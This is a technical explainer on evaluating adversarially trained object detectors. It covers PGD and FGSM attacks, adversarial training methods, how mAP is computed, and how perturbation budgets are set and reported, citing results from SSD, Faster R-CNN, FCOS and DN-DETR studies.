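# Measuring the robustness of adversarially trained object detectors and its cost in clean accuracy

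## Detectors, attacks and adversarial training

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds and labels the objects in an image. Given a street photograph, it returns a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. Surveillance systems and self-driving cars use such models. Like image classifiers, detectors fail on adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make the model go wrong. The usual countermeasure is adversarial training, which means training the detector on such images. This makes the detector harder to fool but tends to make it less accurate on ordinary photographs. An evaluation therefore needs two scores, one on ordinary images and one on attacked images, and the second depends heavily on how the evaluator runs the attack.

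### What a detector computes

*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) describes a detector as a function that takes an image x, with pixel values from 0 to 255, and returns K detections, where K varies from image to image. Each detection has a vector of class probabilities, with one entry for "background", and a box given by its position, width and height.

Most detectors have two trainable parts. The backbone is a general feature-extracting network, such as VGG16 or ResNet-50, which developers usually pretrain on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset. The detection head turns the backbone's features into class scores and boxes. Many designs place another module between the two to merge features from several scales. The head often produces several overlapping boxes for one object, so a final routine called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with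 the highest score and discards its near-duplicates. The training loss applies to the raw predictions, before this routine runs, so an attack that uses that loss also bypasses the routine.

Four detector designs recur in the robustness literature:

- **SSD**, which Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015), in *SSD*, introduced, makes all its predictions in a single pass. It lays a fixed set of "default boxes" over the image, four or six at each position of several feature maps, and predicts class scores and a shape correction for each.
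- **Faster R-CNN**, from Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, works in two stages. A small network first proposes regions likely to contain some object, and a second network classifies each region and refines its box.
- **FCOS** is a single-pass detector without default boxes. As *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) describes it, each location on the feature map that falls inside an object predicts its own distance to the four sides of the box. A further "center-ness" output estimates how near the location lies to the object's middle, and *LipSSD* (2026) uses FCOS to check whether results found on SSD carry over to a different design.
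- **DETR**, the subject of *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), predicts the whole set of objects at once with a transformer. Training pairs each true object with exactly one prediction, which removes the need for non-maximum suppression. Robustness studies have used a descendant, DN-DETR, because it trains faster.

All of them learn by reducing a loss with two terms. For an image with K labelled objects, Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, write it as

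$$\mathcal{L}_d = \mathcal{L}_{cls} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} l_{cls}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} l_{reg}(\hat{b}_i, b_i)$$

y and b are the true class and box, and the hats mark the detector's predictions. The classification term is typically a cross-entropy, which grows as the predicted probability of the true class falls. The regression term measures how far the predicted box coordinates are from the true ones.

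This compact form omits which boxes each term covers, which matters to an attacker. In SSD, most default boxes match no object, and the correct answer for them is "background". Liu and colleagues include the worst classified of these in the classification term, up to three for every matched box, while the regression term covers matched boxes only. Raising the classification loss can therefore both suppress real objects and make the detector report objects where there are none. SSD gives the two terms equal weight, whereas Ren and colleagues multiply the regression term of their proposal network by 10 to offset differences in how they normalise the terms.

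### Perturbations, FGSM and PGD

An adversarial perturbation is a grid of small numbers, one for each pixel value, that the attacker adds to the image. The attacker works within a budget ε: no pixel value may change by more than ε. Since the largest single change is the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, the permitted images form an L-infinity ball around the original x. With the limits of the pixel range added, the set is

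$$S_x = \{\, x' \in [0,255]^n : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

A 300 × 300 colour image, the input size of the smaller SSD, has 270,000 pixel values. With ε = 8, the attacker may raise or lower all of them at once, each by up to 8 levels out of 255.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show why such small changes do so much harm. A linear unit multiplies n inputs by n weights of average size m and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by ε·m·n. Each shift is tiny, but they all raise the output, so their total effect grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

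Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct answer, which for a detector includes the boxes. The gradient with respect to the image gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel value, and the attacker moves each value by the full ε in that direction. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

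FGSM treats the loss as a straight slope across the whole ball. Where the loss surface bends, one long step can miss the worst points. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S_x}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size α sets how far each pixel value may move in one step. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted set back to the nearest edge of that set. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a value that starts at its original level can reach the edge of the ball in four steps, and later steps can move it back if the gradient changes sign.

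PGD became the standard attack largely through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments used classifiers on two sets of very small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the evidence may not hold for detectors, which have a more complicated loss and far larger inputs.

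Against a detector, the attacker can use either the full detection loss or only one of its terms as 𝓛. The attack that maximises only the classification term is called A_cls, and the one that maximises only the regression term is called A_reg, or A_loc in some papers.

### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues state the aim of adversarial training as a min-max problem. With the detection loss put in, it reads

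$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,b)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in S_x} \mathcal{L}_d\big(f_\theta(x'), y, b\big) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack: find the permitted image on which the present detector does worst. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss to reduce is the loss on that worst image. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses PGD or FGSM as an approximation. One training step with a K-step PGD attack runs as follows:

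1. Draw a batch of training images with their true labels and boxes.
2. Move each image to a random point inside its ball.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take K PGD steps, each of which changes the images so as to raise the loss.
4. Run the detector on the attacked images and compute the loss against the original labels and boxes. These are still correct, because the objects have not changed or moved.
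5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step downhill.

The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. When the attack in step 3 maximises the detector's ordinary total loss and the developer adds nothing else, the procedure is plain adversarial training, the baseline for every more elaborate method. Li and colleagues call it VANAT.

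Researchers have differed on how strong the training attack should be and whether to keep clean images in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and FGSM images equally. In their test on handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, citing earlier work, that training only on one-step attacks protects a model only against such attacks. Mądry and colleagues therefore trained on multi-step PGD, using only attacked images.

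Adversarial training is slow because of the multi-step attack. Each PGD step needs a complete forward and backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a normal weight update. A K-step attack followed by one update therefore takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues needed 780 minutes to train a classifier normally, and list 5,418 minutes for training with seven-step PGD. Detectors need even more computation because they are larger models and take larger images.

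### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues removed most of this overhead by computing the image gradient in the same backward pass as the weight gradient, which takes almost no extra computation. Their method runs the network on the batch plus the current perturbation δ and performs a single backward pass. It then updates the weights to reduce the loss, adds ε times the sign of the image gradient to δ to increase the loss, and clips δ to the range from −ε to ε.

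That gives each image only one attack step, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row. To keep the total computation constant, it divides the number of passes through the dataset by m. The perturbation left over from one batch becomes the starting point for the next, even though the next batch contains different images.

The procedure differs from the min-max recipe in two ways. The weights change between attack steps, so each perturbation is computed on a slightly older version of the model. Each attack step also has the full length ε, as in FGSM, whereas PGD takes several shorter steps. These changes did little harm on CIFAR-10. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, and the classifier kept 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for the model trained with seven-step PGD. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 86.0% compared with 87.3%.

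"Free" adversarial training is free compared with an equally long run of ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) argues that ordinary training can be much shorter than that, since the free method still took over ten hours to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, while a standard one can be trained in minutes.

Free training still saves a lot of time for detectors. Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, a dataset of photographs with 20 object classes, once with free training at m = 4 and once with ten-step PGD, which took about ten times as long. Average precision on clean images was 69.7 with free training and 68.9 with PGD, and under A_cls it was 32.2 and 32.4. A paper's use of free training is therefore not in itself a reason to suspect that its model was weakly trained.

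### MTD, CWAT and RobustDet

Three defences designed for detectors appear as baselines throughout the literature. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still uses the first two as its examples of adversarial training and the third as its example of a robust architecture.

**MTD** is Zhang and Wang's method. They found that the gradients of the classification and regression losses point in partly conflicting directions, so an attack on their sum can be a poor compromise. For each training image, MTD makes one FGSM-type attack on the classification loss and another on the regression loss, and trains on whichever raises the total loss more.

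*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) introduces **CWAT**. When one class or object dominates an image's loss, an attack leaves the others almost untouched. CWAT spreads the attack more evenly by capping each object's loss and averaging within each class before averaging across classes. A faster version uses free training with m = 4.

**RobustDet**, introduced by Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, changes the network architecture. They argue that learning from clean images conflicts with learning from attacked ones when both use the same weights. They add a small discriminator that estimates whether an image is clean or attacked and mixes several sets of convolution filters accordingly. An optional module trains the features to reconstruct the clean image. Some papers call the method AARD. Li and colleagues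 dispute its reported robustness.

### The two scores

Each of these methods has to be judged on both clean mAP and robust mAP. Clean mAP is the detector's mean average precision on unaltered test images, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many of the objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Robust mAP is the same score on the same images after an attack, and it is meaningful only when reported with the attack's settings.

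Zhang and Wang reported the first results for adversarially trained detectors in 2019, using the Pascal VOC 2007 test images. Their standard SSD reached a mAP of 72.1 on clean images and 1.5 under an attack on its classification loss with a budget of 8. Their adversarially trained model, MTD, which has the same architecture, scored 48.0 on clean images and 29.1 under the same attack. Adversarial training therefore raised mAP under attack by 27.6 points and lowered clean mAP by 24.1. These figures are for a small detector and an attack of that period, and researchers have since strengthened both the attacks and the training.

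## Choosing the test images and computing average precision

To measure clean and robust mAP, an evaluator needs labelled test images and a rule for turning the detector's boxes into a score. Both affect the result even before the evaluator sets a budget or chooses an attack.

### Which images to use

Most robustness papers follow the "07+12" protocol for Pascal VOC. They train on the 16,551 combined training and validation images of the 2007 and 2012 editions and test on the 4,952 test images of 2007. COCO is a larger dataset, with 80 classes to VOC's 20. Li and colleagues train on the 118,287 images of its 2017 training split and test on the 5,000 validation images. COCO is also harder. Zhang and Wang's standard SSD reached a clean AP50 of 72.1 on VOC and 39.8 on COCO.

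Researchers still test on VOC 2007 because an attack needs labels. PGD raises a loss that depends on the true class and box of every object. Everingham and Winn (2007) promised in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* to release the 2007 test labels after the competition. For later editions, the organisers kept the test labels private and scored entries on a server (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*). The server could score a detector's output on attacked images, but outside researchers could not compute the attack without the labels. Zhang and Wang leave out the VOC 2012 test set for this reason. COCO's test labels are also hidden (*COCO detection evaluation metric*), so its validation images have to serve as the test set.

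Everingham and Winn told VOC entrants to tune every parameter on the training and validation images alone. But the 07+12 protocol uses VOC's validation images for training, and on COCO the validation images are the test set, so neither dataset has spare images for tuning. A developer who has to choose a learning rate or a stopping point should set aside some of the training images.

Older COCO papers use different names for the splits. Zhang and Wang trained on "train+valminusminival 2014", about 120,000 images, and tested on "minival 2014", about 5,000. *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Huang and Pan, 2020) used the same splits. The 2017 release renamed the splits but did not change which images they contain, so the test images are the same.

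A mismatch between training and test images can lower robust mAP without changing clean mAP. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) tested COCO-trained detectors on the VOC 2007 test set. Fine-tuning one of them, YOLOv3, on ordinary VOC images left its clean mAP at 75.8 but raised its mAP under EBAD, an attack that makes detectors mislabel objects, from 22.0 to 48.7 at a budget of 10. The researchers attribute the gain to the smaller gap between training and test data. An adversarially fine-tuned detector should therefore be compared with one fine-tuned on clean images from the same dataset, so that the defence isn't credited with gains from ordinary fine-tuning.

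Some evaluators attack only a subset of the test images to save time. Running a 20-step PGD attack against one detector on the full VOC 2007 test set takes about 99,000 forward and backward passes. Other attacks are slower. Winter and colleagues measured 44 seconds per image for OSFD, which distorts a detector's internal features. At that rate, the full test set would take about 60 hours. They note that OSFD's developers tested it on a sample of 2,000 images from VOC 2012.

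Scores from a small sample are less certain. An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which redraws the test images at random with replacement many times and recomputes the score each time to see how much it varies. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) did this with 1,000 resamples for detectors that search for people in artificially darkened drone photographs. Faster R-CNN found 45.1% of the people at the mildest darkness on a test set of 101 images, with a 95% interval from 36.5% to 54.0%, and 41.9% on another set of 862 images, with an interval from 38.9% to 45.2%. On a few hundred images, a gap of two or three points between defences is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Anyone who uses a subset should draw it at random, publish the list of images and compute clean mAP on the same ones.

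### Average precision by hand

Scoring starts by deciding which detections are right. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\mathrm{area}(B_p \cap B_{gt})}{\mathrm{area}(B_p \cup B_{gt})}$$

Under the VOC rules, a detection is correct if its class is correct and its IoU with a true object exceeds 0.5. Each object can match only one detection, so five boxes on the same dog count as one correct detection and four wrong ones. The rules ignore objects that the annotators marked as "difficult".

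The evaluator then pools all detections of one class across the test images, sorts them by confidence score, and computes precision and recall at each position in the list. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all true objects found so far.

Suppose a class has four objects in the test set, and the detector returns four boxes. From highest score to lowest, the boxes are right, right, wrong and right, so the detector misses one object. Now suppose an attack leaves these boxes unchanged but makes the detector return a fifth, on empty background, with the highest score.

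| Detection, by score | Clean precision | Clean recall | Attacked precision | Attacked recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New false box | – | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Right | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after one adjustment. At each recall level, the evaluator uses the best precision reached at that level or any higher one, which removes the dips in the curve. With r for the successive recall levels and p for precision:

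$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_i (r_{i+1} - r_i)\, \max_{r' \ge r_{i+1}} p(r')$$

On the clean images, AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875. The last quarter of the recall axis adds nothing because the detector missed the fourth object. Under attack, the best precision available is 2/3 for the first two objects and 0.6 for the third, so AP is 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.483.

AP has fallen by about 0.2 although the detector still finds the same three objects. If the attack had instead erased the lowest-scoring correct box, AP would have been 0.50, so in this example one confident false box lowers AP more than one lost object. The same false box at the bottom of the list would not have lowered AP, since no correct detection would come after it.

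mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. Each class has equal weight, however many objects it contains. In the VOC 2007 training and validation images, people make up 4,690 of the 12,608 objects that count and sheep only 257, yet each class contributes one twentieth of mAP.

### The 11-point and all-point rules

The calculation above uses the all-point rule. VOC 2007 used a coarser rule, which averages the adjusted precision at eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1). In the example, the adjusted precision is 1 at the six levels up to 0.5, 0.75 at 0.6 and 0.7, and 0 at the last three. The 11-point AP is therefore 7.5/11 = 0.682 on clean images, and it falls to 0.473 under attack.

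Everingham and colleagues report that the competition switched from sampled points to all points in 2010. Both rules remain in use for the 2007 test images, and Detectron2, a software library for object detection, offers both through a setting called "use_07_metric". The two results in the example differ by about one point on the 100-point scale, which is as large as the gap between some competing defences. An evaluator should name the rule and use it for both clean and robust mAP. COCO uses its own rule, which samples precision at 101 recall levels.

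### Stricter overlap: AP75 and COCO AP

At an overlap threshold of 0.5, a badly placed box can still count as correct. COCO therefore reports AP at several thresholds, listed in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*. AP50 uses a threshold of 0.5, as VOC does, and AP75 uses 0.75. COCO AP, the dataset's main measure, is the mean AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

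If the three right boxes among the four clean detections from earlier each have an IoU of 0.8, AP50 and AP75 are both 0.6875. If an attack then shifts the highest-scoring box until its IoU is 0.6, AP50 does not change, because 0.6 still clears the 0.5 threshold. At 0.75, that box is now wrong, so the sequence becomes wrong, right, wrong, right, and AP75 falls to 0.25. The mean over the ten thresholds drops from 0.481 to 0.306, so reporting only AP50 would hide the attack's effect.

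The same thing happens with real detectors. Li and colleagues trained three detector designs on COCO with plain adversarial training, starting from backbones that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They attacked each detector with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 4 to increase either the box-regression loss (A_reg) or the classification loss (A_cls).

| Detector | Measure | Clean | Under A_reg | Under A_cls |
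|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | AP50 | 49.3 | 40.5 | 25.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | AP75 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 15.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO AP | 29.9 | 19.7 | 14.8 |
| FCOS | AP50 | 46.6 | 44.4 | 25.2 |
| FCOS | AP75 | 32.4 | 28.0 | 15.9 |
| FCOS | COCO AP | 30.5 | 27.1 | 15.5 |
| DN-DETR | AP50 | 49.1 | 43.8 | 27.7 |
| DN-DETR | AP75 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| DN-DETR | COCO AP | 31.8 | 25.0 | 16.8 |

Under A_reg, Faster R-CNN keeps 82% of its clean AP50 but only 54% of its clean AP75. The detector still finds most objects, but many of its boxes no longer fit well. FCOS's lead over Faster R-CNN under this attack also grows from 3.9 points in AP50 to 11 points in AP75.

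Under A_cls, the choice of threshold matters much less because a missing object or a false alarm counts as an error at every threshold. Faster R-CNN keeps about half its score by either measure. The measure therefore affects how harmful A_reg appears compared with A_cls.

Li and colleagues focus on AP50, which they regard as the more practical measure. That is reasonable for a system that only has to detect that a person is present. A robot that grasps objects, or a car that estimates distance from the size of a box, also needs the box to fit the object closely, so its evaluator should report AP75 or COCO AP as well. All of these metrics can be computed from the same detections, so reporting them requires no further attacks.

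### Small objects

COCO also computes AP separately for small objects (area below 32 × 32 pixels), medium objects, and large objects (area above 96 × 96 pixels). About 41% of the objects in COCO are small. The table gives the results for the same three detectors, averaged over the ten overlap thresholds.

| Detector | Small, clean | Small, A_cls | Large, clean | Large, A_cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
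| Faster R-CNN | 15.0 | 5.6 | 40.7 | 22.2 |
| FCOS | 16.4 | 6.4 | 40.8 | 22.4 |
| DN-DETR | 12.5 | 5.3 | 49.6 | 26.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness at each object size depends on its clean accuracy at that size. DN-DETR, for example, is the best of the three detectors on large objects and the worst on small ones, both before and after the attack. Clean accuracy explains the ranking, but the detectors also lose a larger share of their AP on small objects, keeping between 37% and 42% of it, compared with about 55% on large ones. Li and colleagues suggest, without testing it separately, that features designed to help with small objects, such as combining several image scales, stop working properly under attack. In 2019, Zhang and Wang had already listed small objects among the failures of their robust detector.

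A detector can therefore have an acceptable overall score while missing almost all small objects. If it is meant to find distant pedestrians in camera images, AP on small objects may be more relevant than the overall score.

### What kind of mistakes the attack causes

Zhang and Wang saw mislabeled objects, missed objects and boxes where there was no object in the output of a standard SSD under attack. All three errors lower mAP, so it is impossible to tell from mAP alone which of them occurred.

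To separate the causes, Li and colleagues used COCO's analysis tool, which starts from a strict precision-recall curve and discounts one type of error at a time. It first relaxes the overlap requirement, then discounts confusion with similar classes, with other classes and with the background, and finally discounts missed objects. The area gained under the curve at each stage shows how much that type of error had lowered average precision. For all three detectors, A_cls mainly caused missed objects and confusion with the background. Both are expected because the classification loss covers background boxes as well as objects.

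Winter and colleagues propose two measures that are easier to put in a table. **AP_loc** is mAP with all classes merged into one, so a box counts as correct if it fits any object, whatever its label. The **classification success ratio (CSR)** measures classification. It is the fraction of all true objects for which the highest-scoring box with sufficient overlap has the correct class.

The results for a standard YOLOv3 show what the two measures add:

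| Condition | mAP | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| EBAD, budget 30 | 19.3 | 64.1 | 42.0 |
| OSFD | 6.6 | 5.2 | 25.6 |

Both attacks cut mAP severely. Under EBAD, most boxes are still in the right places but have the wrong labels, whereas OSFD also ruins the detector's ability to locate objects. A system that brakes for any obstacle might still work under EBAD but would fail under OSFD.

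CSR's denominator includes objects that the detector missed, so CSR is not independent of localisation failures, although Winter and colleagues present it as a measure of classification that is. If an attack hides 40 of 100 objects, CSR falls as far as if the attack had changed their labels. Only comparing CSR with AP_loc can distinguish the two cases. To isolate classification, an evaluator could divide instead by the number of objects that have a sufficiently overlapping box. CSR also doesn't count false boxes on empty background, and it pools all objects, so on VOC it depends heavily on the "person" class.

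### Averages over attacks

Xu and colleagues combine clean and adversarial results into one score. They attack each detector with 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps of PGD, at a budget of about 7.7, and call the mean of the four AP50 scores **advAP**. Their overall measure, **acAP**, is the mean of advAP and clean AP50.

Averaging over attacks of different strengths makes a detector look safer than it is, because a real attacker doesn't have to stop after one step. Suppose a detector's AP50 is 40 after one step, 15 after three, and 5 after both five and ten. Its advAP is then 16, although a ten-step attack reduces its AP50 to 5.

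Averaging clean and robust accuracy causes a different problem, because a gain in one can cancel a loss in the other. Xu and colleagues' own results for YOLOv3 on COCO, converted here to the 100-point scale, show the effect:

| Training | Clean AP50 | advAP | acAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5 | 6.5 | 30.5 |
| Plain adversarial training | 49.0 | 8.9 | 29.0 |
| With feature alignment | 51.0 | 12.0 | 31.5 |

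Feature alignment is their own method, which trains the network to produce similar internal features for clean and attacked images. The standard detector has a higher acAP than the one with plain adversarial training, even though it is less robust. On VOC, a Faster R-CNN with a clean AP50 of 82.2 and an advAP of 13.7 has a higher acAP than a YOLOv3 with 72.4 and 20.1. acAP weights clean accuracy and robustness equally, but whether ten points of clean accuracy are worth six points of robustness depends on the application. Reports should therefore give clean mAP and the result of each attack separately, with any average beside them.

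### Scoring at one confidence threshold

AP depends only on the order of the detections, because it covers every possible confidence threshold. A working system has to pick one threshold and discard all boxes below it, so an attack can make it miss objects without changing AP. Suppose the four clean detections have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and an attack halves them all. The order is the same, so AP is still 0.6875. But a system with a threshold of 0.5 found three of the four objects before the attack and now finds none.

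Two evaluations from 2026 score detectors at a fixed threshold. Neither uses PGD on whole images, but their procedures can be applied to it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani study bad visibility, such as smoke, rain and darkness. For each detector and dataset, they choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on clean validation images, then keep it for every degraded condition. Choosing a new threshold for each condition would measure a best case that deployed systems cannot reach, because operators cannot retune them mid-mission.

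They report both AP50 and recall, which together can show whether detections are missing or only have low scores. In the deepest darkness, recall was zero for all three detectors and AP50 was at most 1.0 on the 100-point scale, so lowering the threshold would not have helped. By contrast, a YOLOv11 detector that they had fine-tuned on images with milder darkness found 18.8% of the people at its fixed threshold and had an AP50 of 36.8. AP cannot exceed the recall that a detector reaches with no threshold, so at least about 37% of the people must have had a matching box. Around half of those boxes scored too low for the system to use.

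Recall does not account for false detections, so evaluations should also report precision. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani added simulated sun glare on water, Faster R-CNN still found 62.9% of the people in one dataset, but its false detections rose from 33 to 655 and its precision fell from 96.7% to 51.3%.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, instead use conventional thresholds of 0.5 for ordinary detectors and 0.3 for detectors that search for whatever a text prompt names. They test printed patterns meant to hide the wearer from a detector, but add them to the images digitally. They count success per image, as the share of people the model no longer locates. To exclude failures caused simply by covering part of the body, they count only images in which the model can still locate the person behind a plain grey square of the same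 size. They chose a per-image measure because they also test vision-language models, which return a box without the confidence score that AP needs to rank detections.

A conventional confidence threshold such as 0.5 is simple but can treat detectors unequally. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that the best thresholds on clean images ranged from 0.30 for YOLOv11 to 0.99 for Faster R-CNN, so 0.5 would have been too strict for YOLOv11 and far too lenient for Faster R-CNN. In a PGD evaluation, it is therefore better to choose each detector's threshold on clean images outside the test set and to report precision and recall at that threshold alongside robust mAP.

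## Setting the perturbation budget

Robust mAP falls as the budget ε grows, so an evaluator has to state the budget, its units and the processing stage where it applies.

### Units

Researchers write ε on two scales. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and on this scale the usual budgets for detectors are 8 and 4. Many software libraries divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues use this second scale, and their test budget of 0.03 is equivalent to 7.65 on the first (0.03 × 255). Li and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing the budget as a fraction, such as 8/255.

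| Budget, 0–255 scale | Budget, 0–1 scale | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0078 | 42.1 dB |
| 4 | 0.0157 | 36.1 dB |
| 7.65 | 0.0300 | 30.5 dB |
| 8 | 0.0314 | 30.1 dB |
| 10 | 0.0392 | 28.1 dB |
| 30 | 0.1176 | 18.6 dB |

Normalisation can introduce a third scale. Zhang and Wang only subtract the dataset's mean from each pixel value, which leaves ε unchanged. Many detectors also divide by the standard deviation, roughly 58 levels for photographs, so a budget of 8 becomes about 0.14. If an evaluator applied a budget of 0.03 directly to these normalised values, the attack could change each pixel by only 1.7 levels, and the detector would look far more robust than it is. It is safer to run the attack on the 0–255 values and treat normalisation as the first layer of the model.

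Image files also can't store a change of 7.65. Rounding it to 8 exceeds the budget, so an evaluator who saves the attacked images should round towards the original pixel value. The file format should be lossless because, as Winter and colleagues note, JPEG compression can weaken a perturbation.

### Where 8 and 4 come from

The last column of the table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image distortion in decibels. A higher value means less distortion. PSNR depends on the mean squared error (MSE) between the original and the altered image. If no value changes by more than ε, the MSE cannot exceed ε², which gives a guaranteed minimum:

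$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}} \;\ge\; 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\varepsilon}$$

The minimum PSNR is about 30 dB for ε = 8 and 36 dB for ε = 4. The actual PSNR is usually higher because an attack rarely changes every pixel value by the full budget.

Zhang and Wang set the budget of 8 for VOC because it corresponds to a PSNR of roughly 30 dB. They took that limit from Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), who chose it in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* because lossy image compression typically gives 30 to 50 dB. Zhang and Wang also looked at attacked images and judged the changes at 8 to be noticeable but not very severe. The convention therefore rests on an analogy with image compression and the researchers' own impressions, and neither paper tested what viewers can see.

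PSNR is also a poor predictor of how much harm a perturbation does. When Li, Tian and colleagues added random noise to COCO images, the AP50 of one Faster R-CNN fell only from 59.2 to 58.7. Their attack, RAP, reduced it to 5.1. A control run with random noise at the same budget separates the effect of the attack from that of ordinary image noise, and it takes little compute because it needs no gradients.

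Li and colleagues took the budget of 4 for COCO from attacks on ImageNet classifiers, where it is the common setting. It suits their method because their backbones come from adversarial training on ImageNet. COCO itself doesn't require a smaller budget than VOC. An evaluator would have to use the same budget on both datasets to find out whether a defence works better on one than on the other.

The training budget needs reporting too, because it can differ from the test budget. Xu and colleagues trained their COCO detectors with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 levels, and tested them at 0.03.

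### Reporting a curve

Zhang and Wang ran a 20-step PGD attack at budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Their standard SSD fell from a mAP of about 72 on clean images to about 4 at a budget of 2, while their adversarially trained models declined gradually over the whole range. Testing only at 8 would have shown that the standard detector fails, but not that a budget of 2 is enough to break it. Even 2 is too large to show where the collapse begins, so a test at 1, the smallest change an image file can store, would help.

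Curves are also useful for comparing defences, because the ranking can depend on the budget. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on images from different attacks and tested each version against EBAD, the mislabelling attack, at three budgets:

| Fine-tuned on | Clean mAP | EBAD, 10 | EBAD, 30 | EBAD, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSFD images | 73.5 | 73.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| EBAD images (budget 50) | 68.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 66.0 |

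The detector trained on OSFD images is 3.6 points ahead at a budget of 10 and 12.5 points behind at 50. Testing at only one of these budgets would have been misleading about which defence is better.

Raising an already large budget may barely increase an attack's success rate. In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022), when the attacker has full access to the detector, the main attack's success rate rises from 49.6% at a budget of 10 to 82.4% at 20, then stays between 86% and 89% from 30 to 50. A sweep starting at 30 would have missed almost all of this increase.

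Each budget needs a separate attack, so testing four budgets takes four times as long as testing one. Budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 cover both conventions and the range in which standard detectors fail. If testing all four takes too long, the evaluator can attack all the test images at the main budget and a random subset at the others.

### Before or after resizing

Detection software usually resizes a photograph before the network processes it, and may also pad it with zeros so that all images have the same shape. An attacker can alter either the original photograph or the resized copy, and the same ε allows different changes in the two cases.

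The input size determines how many values the attacker controls. An image of 1333 × 800, a common size for COCO detectors, has about 3.2 million colour values, almost 12 times as many as one of 300 × 300. By Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, the same ε should do more damage to the larger image. But a larger image also gives the detector more pixels per object to use.

The VOC results do not show which effect is stronger. Li and colleagues tested SSD at 300 × 300 and Faster R-CNN at 1000 × 600, both with a budget of 8. For SSD, AP50 under A_cls rose from 20.7 with plain adversarial training from ordinary backbones to 25.2 with adversarially pre-trained backbones. For Faster R-CNN, it rose from 19.0 to 32.2. Li and colleagues attribute Faster R-CNN's larger gain to its higher resolution, but the two detectors also differ in design. Isolating the effect of resolution would require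 training and attacking one detector at several input sizes.

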